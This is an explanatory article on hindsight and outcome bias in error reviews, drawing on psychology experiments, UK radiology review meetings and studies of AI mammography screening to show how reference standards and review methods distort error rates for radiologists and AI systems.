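# Hindsight bias in reviews of AI errors

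## What hindsight bias is and how error reviews work

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it more foreseeable than it was beforehand. It appears when people review mistakes in hospitals, courts and accident investigations, and now when they review AI errors. Researchers have measured its effect in radiology for decades, because hospitals keep old scans and experts can reread them after a cancer has appeared.

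*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a survey of the psychological research, opens with a medical example. A physician reads a patient's X-ray and finds nothing wrong. A later X-ray clearly shows a tumour, and the patient sues. A second physician, who has seen the later image, testifies that the first should have been able to spot the tumour on the earlier one. The question is whether the first physician made an error.

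The testimony shows at most that a person who knows about the tumour can find it on the old image. The court needs to know whether a competent reader who didn't know about the tumour would have found it, and the witness can no longer look at the image without that knowledge.

In radiology, a miss, or false negative, is a failure to report an abnormality that was there. A false alarm, or false positive, is the report of an abnormality that was not there. It can be hard to say whether an abnormality "was there" on an old scan. A faint shadow may look like a tumour in retrospect, even though on the day it looked like one of several meaningless shadows. Screening programmes regularly face this difficulty with interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening examination and before the next one is due.

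### Fischhoff's experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes in full the 1975 experiments behind the idea. Students read a passage of about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. Some of the facts favored the British and others favored the Gurkas. The Gurkas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited raiding, while the older British commanders knew only war in the plains.

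One group read only the passage. Four other groups read it with a final sentence that stated how the war had ended. Each of these four groups got a different ending, so three of them read a false one. Everyone then estimated how probable each of the four endings had been, based on the passage. The table gives the average estimates from one run, with 20 students in each group.

| Ending | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this ending had happened |
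|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true ending) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The figures in the right-hand column add up to about 171%. Each comes from different people, so nobody contradicted themselves. But they had all read the same dozen facts, and given those facts, the endings cannot all have been as likely as the figures suggest.

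Fischhoff repeated the design with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, for a total of 24 comparisons. The estimated probability of the reported ending rose in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Measured in odds, the increase was largest for the endings that had seemed least likely beforehand. This is a problem for anyone who investigates unlikely failures, because knowing the outcome distorts judgments of those failures most.

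The students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered, on a seven-point scale. One fact was that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who knew no ending gave it 4.28, those who had read of a British victory gave it 5.78, and those who had read of a Gurka victory gave it 4.11. For error reviews, this may matter more than the probabilities do, because reviewers spend much of a review picking out the facts that somebody should have noticed, and an unremarkable detail can look like a warning sign to a reviewer who knows the outcome.

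Fischhoff raises the objection that the students may only have been learning from the outcome, since an outcome is evidence. Someone who hears that the Gurkas won may reasonably conclude that a Gurka victory was more likely than it had looked, and nobody can say what the correct probability was for a one-off war.

Two further experiments make it hard to maintain that the students had merely learned something from the ending. If they had, they should have been able to disregard it when asked. In one experiment, 80 students read an ending and had to answer as they would have without it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points higher, on average, than those of people who did not know it. In the other, 94 students had to guess the answers of students elsewhere who had not learned the ending, and the gap was 8.7 points. Neither figure differs significantly from the original 10.8.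 The effect was uneven, though. Students who had to disregard a British victory put its probability at 29.8%, almost the same as the 29.4% from those who did not know the outcome.

Later attempts to replicate this task have also had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, lists three. One from 2021, with 890 participants, found a clear effect when it repeated the experiment with the instruction to disregard the ending. Attempts from 2024 and 2025 failed. The two failures deserve some weight, but the evidence for the bias extends beyond this task. Roese and Vohs counted more than 800 papers on it and cite demonstrations in medical diagnosis, auditing, labour disputes and sport. It is less certain how large and dependable the effect is in a given setting, which is a reason to measure it among the people who do the reviewing.

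### Three things that go under one name

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three components. Memory distortion is misremembering one's earlier judgement ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that the event was bound to occur ("it had to happen"). Foreseeability is the belief that one could have predicted it ("I knew it would happen"). They treat these as levels, with memory at the bottom and beliefs about one's ability to predict at the top, but acknowledge that the evidence for separating them is still sparse.

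The division is useful in a review because the components affect different people. Memory distortion can affect only someone who made a judgement beforehand, such as the radiologist who read the original scan, or the engineer who approved an AI system and now wrongly recalls having had doubts. An outside expert made no earlier judgement but is still at risk of foreseeability, the sincere conviction that "I would have caught that".

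It is still reasonable to learn from outcomes. Roese and Vohs distinguish between using that knowledge to make later decisions and using it to judge earlier ones. A doctor should use the newer X-ray to decide on treatment, but it is a mistake to judge the earlier doctor as if they had seen it.

Visual hindsight bias means seeing something in an image more easily because one already knows what it shows. Unlike with historical passages, this knowledge seems to change what people perceive as well as what they conclude. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, describes a lecture in which the speaker, Duszak, briefly showed radiologists a page from the children's book "Where's Waldo?". Nobody found Waldo, but everybody did on the next slide, where he was circled and arrows pointed to the spot. This would be worthless as an experiment, since the arrows gave the answer away, but it illustrates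 the position of an expert witness, who cannot look at the old scan without already knowing what it shows. Psychologists have also run proper experiments on radiologists.

### Outcome bias

A reviewer who avoids hindsight bias can still be unfair through outcome bias, which is judging the same decision as worse because it turned out badly. This can happen without the reviewer thinking the bad result was foreseeable, or even likely.

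Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, separated the two by keeping the odds the same. They asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

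The students knew the risk was 8% in both versions, so they didn't have to estimate what was foreseeable. The versions differed only in the outcome, which was a matter of luck. Each student rated both versions at separate points in the questionnaire. Many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which if anything made the gap between the ratings smaller. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants whether outcomes should count in such ratings. Seven said no, but their own ratings still showed the bias.

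*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reran many classic experiments in a survey of 2,058 Americans, a much larger sample. Here each person saw only one version. On the same scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure. When the same people answered again some weeks later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04.

The two groups did not rate the same decision, so this is not a clean replication. The operation that succeeded had an 8% risk of death, while the one that failed had only a 2% risk. Life expectancy after surgery also differs in the survey's online questionnaire, which gives 75 under *Block: Outcome bias - failure* and 70 under *Block: Outcome bias - success*. (The paper's appendix prints 70 for both.) The gap of 0.78 probably understates the bias, because people rated the decision lower when the patient died even though that operation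 was less risky.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a replication without that problem. The preregistered study recruited 692 people online and found a large outcome bias, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. The effect was still 0.64 among participants who said that outcomes should not count, so holding that view did little to prevent the bias. In this small set of studies, outcome bias has stronger replications than hindsight bias.

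Toubia and colleagues also had a language model answer the survey as each participant. The simulated participants showed no significant outcome bias in the bypass case, but all of them called the decision correct. This result doesn't show that a language model would review errors well, because a reviewer who approves every decision has no outcome bias but also finds no mistakes.

### How a radiology review meeting runs

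Nearly all radiology departments in the United Kingdom hold regular meetings to review cases in which a second reading differed from the first. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for radiology events and learning meetings* (2020) describes how these meetings should work. Each step in the procedure affects what a department can conclude.

A case begins when a second reader notices something that the original report left out. This can happen when a radiologist reporting a new scan looks at the patient's previous one, when colleagues prepare for a cancer team meeting, when a clinician asks for another opinion, or when a biopsy result comes back. The second reader must always record the difference and tell the original reader. If it looks like an error, the referring clinician must be told too. The second reader can also send the case to the chair of the review meeting, so the cases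 reviewed are not a random sample. Every radiologist is supposed to contribute at least one case a year, and trainees and radiographers may also contribute.

The chair warns the original reader by email, so that the case does not come as a surprise, and then removes the names of the patient and both readers. The chair also collects the images and the original request form, so that the meeting sees the information the original reader had. This safeguard is limited, because the chair may add the follow-up and the outcome, and some chairs paste still images onto slides. The Royal College of Radiologists notes that a slide shows a single slice of the scan. The original reader had to search the whole stack, but the meeting sees a slice that someone has already picked out.

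The department then discusses the case and agrees on learning points, which the chair circulates. It does not score the original reader. The Royal College of Radiologists advises against scoring because it regards it as an exercise in judgement that adds nothing to learning, feeds a culture of blame and is no longer a valid measure. It also lists phrases to avoid, including "I wouldn't have missed that", which is a claim of foreseeability. Another reason not to score is that people submit cases voluntarily, and they would stop if managers could use the meeting to discipline people. For the same reason, the meeting accepts "good spots", findings that a reader caught and others might easily have overlooked.

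Under English law, health providers have a duty of candour, which means they must be open with patients when care goes wrong. To decide whether that duty applies, a separate, closed panel of at least three consultant radiologists rules on whether the original reader could have identified the finding at the time.

The panel's question depends on the difference between a discrepancy and an error. The College defines a discrepancy as any case where a later review or later information leads to an opinion different from the original report. Published rates range from 3% to 30% of reports. A discrepancy is an error only if most radiologists should reasonably have been expected to see the finding at the time. If most would also have missed the finding, and it became recognisable only with later information, the case is a discrepancy but not an error.

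In the lawsuit, the second physician's testimony proves a discrepancy, but proving an error would require knowing what most physicians would have reported from the old X-ray alone.

The definition is sensible but very hard to apply, because three consultants who know that there was something to find must work out what colleagues who did not know would have done. Fischhoff set the 94 students nearly the same task, and they could not do it. Consultants have expertise that the students lacked and may do better, but the procedure still relies on them to imagine not knowing, which is where imagination is least reliable.

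Meetings of this sort are informed reviews: people re-read a case knowing the outcome and, usually, where the abnormality is. That is not a serious drawback for teaching, but measuring how often readers miss things requires a blinded review, in which reviewers re-read the case without knowing its outcome. Even then, they may guess that every scan contains an abnormality. A mixed review addresses this by mixing the cases of interest with normal ones. An embedded review adds old cases to routine work, so that the readers do not know they are reviewing. Researchers can also add control cases, whose answers they already know, to measure the reviewers' own errors.

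### Two ways to get an AI system's failure rate wrong

A failure rate for an AI system depends on the same kind of judgement, because somebody must choose a reference standard, the answer they treat as true when marking an output right or wrong. For a cancer scan, that is often a diagnosis made months or years later, so the standard already relies on hindsight when the review begins.

Suppose an AI system clears 10,000 scans as normal, and 40 of those patients later turn out to have cancer. Reviewers who know where each tumour grew might find signs of it on 30 of the old scans, while reviewers who don't know might flag only 10. The system's outputs are the same in both cases, but the first group records 30 misses and the second records 10. Reviewers who know the outcome can therefore inflate the failure rate by treating unforeseeable failures as obvious and counting discrepancies as errors.

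Reviews can also miss failures. Reviewers may excuse a real error by saying that everything looks clear in retrospect, and the better known hindsight bias becomes, the easier that excuse is to make. Other failures are never examined. Baron and Hershey remark that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turned out well. An AI system's reckless step therefore tends not to be reviewed if it causes no harm. The 40 cancers in the example are likewise only the ones that were discovered.

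These distortions do not reliably cancel out. An organisation can judge the few failures that reached the newspapers harshly and be unaware of the rest. Unlike human readers, AI systems can be checked by replay, which means running the system again from the inputs it had when it failed. Those inputs do not include the outcome, but the people who judge the new answer still know it.

The problem gets worse when someone compares the AI's error rate with a human baseline, the error rate of people on the same task. If a hospital puts every AI miss through an informed review but counts a radiologist's miss only when a patient complains, it cannot tell from those figures which of the two reads scans better.

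## Which errors come up for review

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) gives radiologists' error rate as 3–5% in day-to-day reporting and an average of 30% in retrospective studies. An AI system that missed 10% of abnormal scans would look at least twice as error-prone as a radiologist when compared with the day-to-day rate, but only a third as error-prone when compared with the retrospective rate.

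### Where the two rates come from

The higher figure goes back to L. Henry Garland, a Californian radiologist who studied the accuracy of diagnosis in the 1940s and 1950s. Garland found that experienced radiologists missed about 30% of the chest films that showed disease. Some colleagues replied that this rate did not apply to their everyday work. They were partly right, because most of the films they read were normal, and a reader cannot miss disease on a normal film.

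Garland explained the difference with an example of 100 films, 10 of which show disease. A reader misses three of the 10 and raises false alarms on two of the 90 normal films. That is an error rate of 5%. But the purpose is to find disease, and the reader misses 30% of the films that show it. Garland also gave a combined rate of about 32%, which includes the 2% of normal films the reader got wrong, but this figure is best avoided because it adds percentages of two different totals.

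The lower figure comes from later research on ordinary work, which includes normal scans. *Why Has Evidence of Error-Filled Diagnostic Medicine Not Led to Changes* (Shore, 2007) summarises a review by the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who put the average error rate at 3.5–4% for a mix of normal and abnormal films and 30% for abnormal films alone.

Suppose a department reads 10,000 films, of which 1,000 are abnormal, and its radiologists miss 300 of those. Suppose also that only 100 of the misses ever come to light. Leaving false alarms aside, the department could report any of these rates:

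| Misses counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 1,000 abnormal films | 30% |
| All 300 | 10,000 films | 3% |
| The 100 that came to light | 10,000 films | 1% |
| The 100 that came to light | 800 films known to be abnormal | 12.5% |

The department can see only the last two rows. It doesn't know about the other 200 misses, so it counts those films as normal. This lowers its count of both misses and abnormal films, so it would believe it had caught 87.5% of the disease when it had caught 70%.

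The same readers can have a high error rate on abnormal cases and a low one across all examinations. In *Reducing risk in the emergency department*, 35 radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, gave a first opinion on emergency images for a year. Across 6,290 examinations, they caught 71.1% of the abnormal cases and so missed about 29%, yet their opinion was correct 92.0% of the time. These averages imply that roughly 23% of the examinations were abnormal and that misses made up about 7% of the total. The radiographers missed nearly the same share of abnormal cases as the invented department, but their misses were more than twice as large a share of all examinations because more of those examinations were abnormal. In breast screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer, a reader who missed 30% of the cancers would miss one on only about 0.2% of scans.

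The denominator explains much, but not all, of the gap between 3–5% and 30%. Some of the high rates that Brady lists are shares of all the scans in a study, but they count disagreements between readings, which are not necessarily errors. When specialists reread brain and spine scans that general radiologists had reported, they had major disagreements with 13% of the reports and minor ones with another 21%. In another study, three abdominal radiologists reread 60 CT scans without knowing the original reports. They had major disagreements with colleagues' reports in 26% of cases and with their own earlier reports in 32%.

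The 30% miss rate is an average of very different studies. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* reports error rates from 13% to 90% in academic settings, depending on the experimental conditions and the definition of an error. In the Radiological Society of North America's *Human Factors Drive Radiology Error Rates*, the radiologist Michael Bruno remarks that the error rate is the same as in 1949 despite new technology. He may be right, but researchers choose the films for these tests and could get a 30% miss rate in any decade by choosing hard enough ones.

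### How an error comes to light

Outside such tests, somebody has to notice an error before anyone can review it. Zwaan and Singh (2015) point out in *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* that the kinds of error researchers find depend largely on where they look. For example, medical records reveal different kinds than patients' own reports do.

The most obvious way for an error to come up for review is through a later diagnosis. This leaves out patients who never return or who go to another hospital, and abnormalities that never grow enough to attract attention. It can also bring in cases where there was nothing to miss at the first visit. Zwaan and Singh describe a patient with a cough and a mild fever whose first doctor diagnoses influenza. Two days later the fever is higher, and a second doctor finds pneumonia on an X-ray. The first doctor may have overlooked the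 pneumonia, or the patient may not have had it yet.

Many other cases come from second opinions. *Evidence-based anatomical review areas derived from systematic analysis of cases* (Chin, Weir-McCall and colleagues, 2017) analysed 561 errors from a Scottish teaching hospital's review meetings between 2007 and 2012. The errors had been found through later scans, treatment meetings and clinicians' feedback. Patients with complicated illnesses get more of this follow-up than people who have one normal scan and no further appointments.

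The Scottish collection also contains only 28 false alarms, against 381 misses. One reason may be that a missed tumour is eventually discovered, whereas a false alarm often ends with a reassuring follow-up test and no complaint about the original report. In the emergency study, radiographers had 40 misses and 10 false alarms on ankle X-rays, a much less lopsided ratio. The readers and images were different, so the comparison is only weak evidence that false alarms are underrepresented at review meetings.

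Patients can complain only if they know or suspect that something went wrong. They are unlikely to complain about a miss that did no harm, and they may never hear of one that did. Medical Protection, an organisation that gives doctors legal support, analysed more than 100 complaints about radiologists, most of them from patients. Missed and delayed diagnoses were one theme, but patients also complained about rudeness, poor consent procedures and biopsy complications.

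Chance also affects which errors come up for review. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes 18 breast cancers found after a screening mammogram had been read as negative. Eight were found as lumps that could be felt, nine on extra MRI scans for women at high risk, and one by accident on a chest CT. Without the MRI programme, half of these cancers would have been found later or not at all, and the mammogram readers' record would have looked better.

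An error that someone notices is reviewed only if somebody submits it. Chin and colleagues call the decision to submit "entirely subjective", but they defend it on the grounds that people tend to choose errors that are clinically important or useful for teaching. This is a reasonable way to choose cases for teaching, but it is less useful for estimating how often errors happen, since people also remember odd cases better than ordinary ones.

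The number of cases that come up for review can change without any change in how accurately radiologists read scans. Koo and Smith (2019), in *Does learning from mistakes have to be painful?*, describe a meeting in Leeds that used to attract fewer than a dozen radiologists and discuss about 20 cases a year. From 2011, the organisers made the cases anonymous, cancelled routine sessions so that staff could attend, linked attendance to appraisals and served a good lunch. Over the next five years they gathered 617 usable cases, about 120 a year. Melanoma, the chair's specialty, was over-represented, and ultrasound was under-represented compared with CT. Later, the number of errors discussed fell because the meeting made room for "good spots".

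The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for Radiology Events and Learning Meetings (REALMs)* (2026), a draft for consultation, would keep the meetings unrecorded and separate from hospital governance. That protects candour but makes the meetings a poor source of error rates.

Other forms of peer review can miss almost all errors. In *Evaluation of Competence in the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, radiologists read 485,661 chest studies, and a quarterly peer review classified 243 missed diagnoses (0.05%). In only 59 of the 243 did reviewers think that a radiologist should have made the diagnosis most of the time or almost always. Garland's rate is a share of abnormal films, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but normal films cannot account for a gap this large. Even if only one film in 10 was abnormal, a 30% miss rate would have produced more than 14,000 misses.

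Collections of cases referred for review can show which kinds of error people bring forward. Donald and Barnard (2012), in *Common patterns in 558 diagnostic radiology errors*, analysed the cases their department had referred for discussion over 92 months, about six a month. They classed 447 of the 558 errors (80%) as perceptual, meaning the radiologist did not see the abnormality, and 111 as interpretative, meaning the radiologist saw it but misjudged it. They scored 56% of the errors as subtle.

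This does not prove that 80% of all radiology errors are perceptual. An overlooked lung nodule is easy to demonstrate at a meeting because the chair can point to it, but colleagues may be slower to submit a questionable judgement about a visible shadow, which is easier to defend. Brady puts the perceptual share at 60–80% across the literature, which suggests that most errors are perceptual, but much of that literature also relies on errors that somebody noticed.

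### Searching reports for "visible in retrospect"

A Japanese hospital tried a method of finding errors that does not depend on anyone submitting a case. When radiologists find something on a new scan and also see it on an older one, they often write in the new report that it was visible in retrospect. Noguchi, Yamashita and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of “visible in retrospect” to monitor false-negative findings in radiological reports*, searched 34 months of reports for such wording, including "looking back", "re-reading" and "addendum". They then read the matching reports and kept those that described a finding absent from the earlier report.

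The search covered 135,251 examinations and identified 962 missed findings (0.71%), or 1.4 per working day. The rate was 0.87% for CT and 0.57% for MRI. Lung lesions missed on CT were the largest group, at 22% of the total.

Searching reports this way takes little effort and catches errors that a radiologist would mention in a report but not take to a meeting. However, it still undercounts errors. Noguchi and colleagues note that doctors are often reluctant to record a colleague's mistake, and that the method cannot find a miss in a patient who was scanned only once. It also cannot find a miss if the second radiologist overlooks the same lesion. Noguchi and colleagues observed that radiologists were more likely to mention serious misses, so the undercount is probably worst for minor ones.

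The method can also overcount, because the radiologists who write "visible in retrospect" are themselves open to hindsight bias.

The 0.71% is closer to the rate at which radiologists recorded past misses than to the rate at which they missed things during those 34 months, because the missed finding was usually on an earlier scan than the one whose report mentions it. Staffing also fell in that time, from ten full-time radiologists and two residents to five or six radiologists. A smaller team may miss more and also have less time to check earlier scans, so a steady rate of recorded misses could hide a decline in accuracy.

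Noguchi and colleagues suggest using the same search to check diagnostic AI. It could find only the AI misses that a radiologist later noticed and wrote down.

### Errors that AI and people share

When an AI system works alongside a radiologist, the easiest AI errors to find are those where the two disagree. If both clear the scan, the case is closed until the patient develops symptoms or has another scan.

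In the invented department, the radiologists missed 300 of 1,000 abnormal films. Suppose an AI also misses 300. If its misses are unrelated to theirs, both will miss about 90 of the same films, and reviewing the disagreements will reveal the AI's other 210 misses. If they share 200 misses, the review will reveal only 100. An AI that copied the radiologists' mistakes exactly would appear to miss nothing. An AI therefore looks more accurate the more its errors overlap with those of the people checking it, and one that learned from radiologists' reports may well have learned to miss some of the same abnormalities.

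In at least one small sample, the AI and the radiologists often missed the same cancers. Researchers checked the AI tool's results on the original mammograms for the 18 breast cancers that were found through lumps, MRI and a chance CT. The tool had marked the cancer in three. In the other 15, it had given a low risk score or marked a different part of the breast, so comparing its results with the radiologists' at the time would not have revealed the cancer.

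The same problem arises outside medicine. A company that learns of its AI agent's mistakes from user complaints will not hear about a wrong answer that the user believed. Driverless cars and human drivers are subject to different rules for reporting crashes, which complicates comparisons between them.

### How the reference standard hides misses

The error rates reported for AI in breast screening depend heavily on which cancers researchers count. In *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024) reviewed seven studies published between 2019 and 2022, with 447,676 examinations. Five tested versions of Transpara, a program that scores each mammogram for suspicion, up to a maximum of 10, and flags those above a threshold the user chooses. At a threshold of 3, the pooled "false negative proportion" was 0.02%, and false alarms occurred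 in 72% of examinations. At a threshold of 9, the figures were 0.12% and 11%.

The miss rate of 0.12% looks excellent partly because Zeng and colleagues divided the misses by all examinations, most of which were of women without cancer. Between 0.6% and 1% of the examinations in these five studies involved a cancer, so a program that cleared every mammogram without analyzing it would have a false negative proportion of at most 1%. The table shows the misses counted in the review as a share of all examinations and as a share of those that involved a cancer.

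| Country of study | Threshold | Cancers counted | Missed by AI | Share of all examinations | Share of cancers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7 | 114 (found at screening) | 9 | 0.05% | 8% |
| Sweden | 5 | 68 (found at screening) | 7 | 0.07% | 10% |
| Denmark | 5 | 1,118 (with interval cancers) | 105 | 0.09% | 9% |
| Spain | 7 | 113 (with interval cancers) | 13 | 0.08% | 12% |
| Norway | 9 | 957 (with interval cancers) | 212 | 0.17% | 22% |

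The German and Swedish studies counted only cancers found at screening, not interval cancers, so if the radiologists and the AI both missed a tumour, both were credited with a correct negative. In the Spanish study, all 13 cancers that the AI missed were interval cancers, and without follow-up none of those misses would have been recorded. In Norway, the AI missed 13% of the cancers found at screening and 55% of the interval cancers.

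An incomplete standard can also make an AI look worse than it is. If the AI flags a cancer that the radiologists overlooked, and nobody follows up with the woman, the study counts the flag as a false alarm.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a larger and newer study, reports results under both standards. It tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 old mammograms from five British screening services. The AI caught 91.3% of the cancers found at that screening round, but only 54.1% when the count included interval cancers and those found at the next round, over 39 months of follow-up. The number of cancers rose from 876 to 2,001, and the number of AI misses from about 76 to about 920, although the AI's outputs had not changed. By the longer standard, the first human reader caught 43.7%, fewer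 than the AI. Comparing that 43.7% with the AI's 91.3% would greatly exaggerate the AI's advantage, because the two figures count different sets of cancers.

The longer follow-up does not give a definitive rate either, because some tumours that doctors found three years later would have been invisible on the original mammogram or not yet there. Some of the AI's successes were also partly luck, because it flagged 25% of the women with interval cancers but marked the exact lesion in only 58% of those cases.

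Kelly and colleagues then ran the system live at 12 screening sites, without letting it affect care. This part of the study was prospective, but it counted only the 73 cancers found during the same screening episode, so it could not show how many the AI and the radiologists had both missed.

The best prospective figures come from a Swedish randomised trial called MASAI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women, half of whom had standard screening by two radiologists. For the other half, AI was used to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and to mark suspicious areas. Over up to two years of follow-up, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is about 82 cancers against 93, based on the group sizes in The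 ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not worse than standard screening by more than the trial's preset margin of 20%.

These interval cancers occurred in 0.16% of women in the AI group and 0.18% of women in the group screened without AI. They made up 19.5% and 26.2% of known cancers, since screening caught 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Random assignment makes this comparison much fairer than one between separate studies, because undiscovered cancers should be about equally common in both groups. The AI group's rates reflect the performance of radiologists working with AI, not the AI alone.

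The share of cancers caught rose mostly because screening found more of them. The published rates imply that screening found about 80 more cancers with AI (340 versus 260), while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Most of the extra cancers probably would not have surfaced within two years. Similar cancers in the standard group presumably remained undiscovered, so they counted neither as cancers nor as misses.

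Not every interval cancer is a miss. Radiologists who looked back at the screening mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers saw no sign of cancer for 82 of the women (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*).

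## What knowing the answer does to a reviewer

Knowing the diagnosis can change what someone sees on an old scan. It can also change how they judge the doctor who missed the tumour, even if the tumour looks no clearer to them than it did to that doctor. Hiding the tumour's position from reviewers may stop hindsight from changing what they see, but it won't make them judge the first doctor fairly if they know that the patient died.

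### How the answer changes what people see

Harley, Carlsen and Loftus (2004) showed people blurred photographs of celebrities that slowly became clear, and asked them to say when they recognised each face. When participants later had to pick the level of blur at which they had recognised the face, they consistently chose a blurrier picture than the one they had needed. *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists* (Schill, Gray and Brady, 2023) describes this work and a similar study, in which children and adults who knew what a blurred object was overestimated how easily their peers would recognise it. An expert witness has to make the same kind of estimate about the doctor who first read a scan.

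A word can help people recognise an unclear picture even if they haven't seen the clear one. In another experiment that Schill and colleagues describe, participants read a word just before they saw an object partly hidden by visual noise, like television static. They recognised the object more easily when the word named it than when the word was unrelated. Reviewers who have read "lung cancer" in a patient's notes may have a similar advantage even if they haven't seen the later scan.

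Chen, Littlefair and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of visual hindsight bias on radiologist perception*, adapted the blurring method for radiologists. They used 15 chest X-rays, each shown at 25 levels of blur and containing one lung nodule, a small round shadow that can be a sign of cancer. Sixteen radiologists first reduced the blur until they could detect the nodule, then increased it until the nodule disappeared. If knowing the nodule's position made no difference, they should have stopped at about the same level both times. The two levels differed significantly (p = 0.02), and the effect was greater for nodules that were harder to see. Burgess and Lien (2022), in *The role of perceptual difficulty in visual hindsight bias for emotional faces*, also found that the bias depends on how hard the image is to make out.

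The gap in Chen's experiment may not be entirely visual. Anyone who hesitates before deciding will stop a little late in both directions, which produces the same gap. Schill and colleagues also point out that the radiologists controlled the blur in one continuous sweep, so they could hold on to the answer they already had. Starting with a blurred picture may also make the first task harder, because people make wrong guesses early and then have trouble giving them up. In that case, part of the gap comes from that difficulty, not from hindsight making the second task easier. The gap disappeared after Chen and colleagues warned the radiologists about hindsight bias, but the warning may have changed their answers without changing what they saw.

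### The mammogram experiment

Schill and colleagues designed their experiment to rule out most of these explanations. At a conference in Chicago in 2019, they tested 34 radiologists who read an average of 2,100 mammograms a year. (The paper's abstract gives 40, but its statistics fit 34.) In each trial, the radiologists saw a mammogram of one breast for three seconds, then rated on a six-point scale how confident they were that it contained a mass (a lump of tissue) or a calcification (a calcium deposit). Every image contained one or the other.

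The mammograms came in sets of six, and each mammogram had five versions, with noise levels from 0% to 45%. For some sets, the radiologists saw all six clear images first, then all six with slight noise, and so on up to the noisiest. For other sets, they began with the noisiest and ended with the clear ones. The order of the six images was random at every noise level. The main comparison was between the 45% versions of images the radiologists had already seen clearly and the 45% versions of images new to them.

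Schill and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a radiologist's ratings rank a randomly chosen calcification image and a randomly chosen mass image in the correct order, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect performance gives 1. At the highest noise level, the AUC was 0.55 for new images and 0.60 for images the radiologists had already seen clearly (p = 0.005).

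The AUC rises only if a radiologist gets better at telling masses from calcifications. If hindsight only lowered the radiologist's threshold for saying "mass", the radiologist would be right about more of the masses and wrong about more of the calcifications. The ratings of both kinds of image would move in the same direction, and the AUC would stay about the same.

In Chen's experiment, the same image stayed on the screen as it grew blurrier, so a radiologist could keep giving the last answer. Schill's experiment shuffled the mammograms, so others usually came in between, some with masses and some with calcifications, and repeating the last answer would not have helped. Early wrong guesses can't explain the result either, because the radiologists who began with the noisiest images had not yet made any guesses about them.

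Memory is harder to rule out, because a radiologist who recognised the outline of a breast through the noise could have remembered that it contained a mass without seeing the mass again. To make this less likely, Schill and colleagues put breasts of similar shape in the same set and did not tell the radiologists that images would repeat. Practice could also have contributed, since the noisiest images came last in the sets that began with clear ones.

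Across all five noise levels together, the order made no significant difference (p = 0.48). This is less of a problem for the hypothesis than it may seem, because the radiologists who started with noise had an advantage on the clear images, having already seen the same images four times. Schill and colleagues had also predicted that the effect would be largest at the highest noise level, where the image itself gives the least information.

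A more serious limitation is that the experiment included no normal mammograms. The radiologists knew that every image was abnormal and only had to say which kind of abnormality it contained. A radiologist at work has to decide whether an image shows any abnormality, and Schill and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not address this. Medical Xpress (2023) went further, saying the results imply that possibly no radiologist could have identified the lesion at first. That may be true of some lesions, but this experiment could not have shown it.

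### Why "visible in retrospect" is not "should have been seen"

The Mayo Lung Project, a screening trial in the 1970s, shows how much this difference can matter. It offered 4,500 clinic patients, all male smokers, screening that included a chest X-ray every four months for six years (Taylor, Fontana and colleagues, 1981, *Some Results of Screening for Early Lung Cancer*). *Impossible errors* (Maskell, 2018) reports that a later review looked back at the earlier X-rays for 50 peripheral cancers, which grow in the outer parts of the lung, and that 90% were visible on at least one of them.

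The reviewers had an easier task than the original radiologists, so finding 45 of the 50 cancers on earlier films doesn't mean the radiologists should have caught that many. The reviewers knew that each patient had cancer and where it was, so they could check the same spot on film after film. A man who attended every appointment would have had about 18 X-rays in six years, and a cancer counted as visible if it appeared on any one of the earlier films. The original radiologists had up to 80,000 films to read, nearly all from men without lung cancer, and nobody had told them where to look.

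The 90% also leaves out the healthy men. Suppose 10% of the roughly 4,400 participants without lung cancer had an equally suspicious spot on some film. A radiologist who reported every such spot would have caught the 45 cancers but also raised about 440 false alarms. It would be hard to blame anyone for letting the faint spots pass. But if only 1% of the healthy men had such a spot, there would have been about one false alarm per cancer caught, and the misses would be much harder to excuse. The review doesn't show which of these is closer to the truth, because it covered only cancers.

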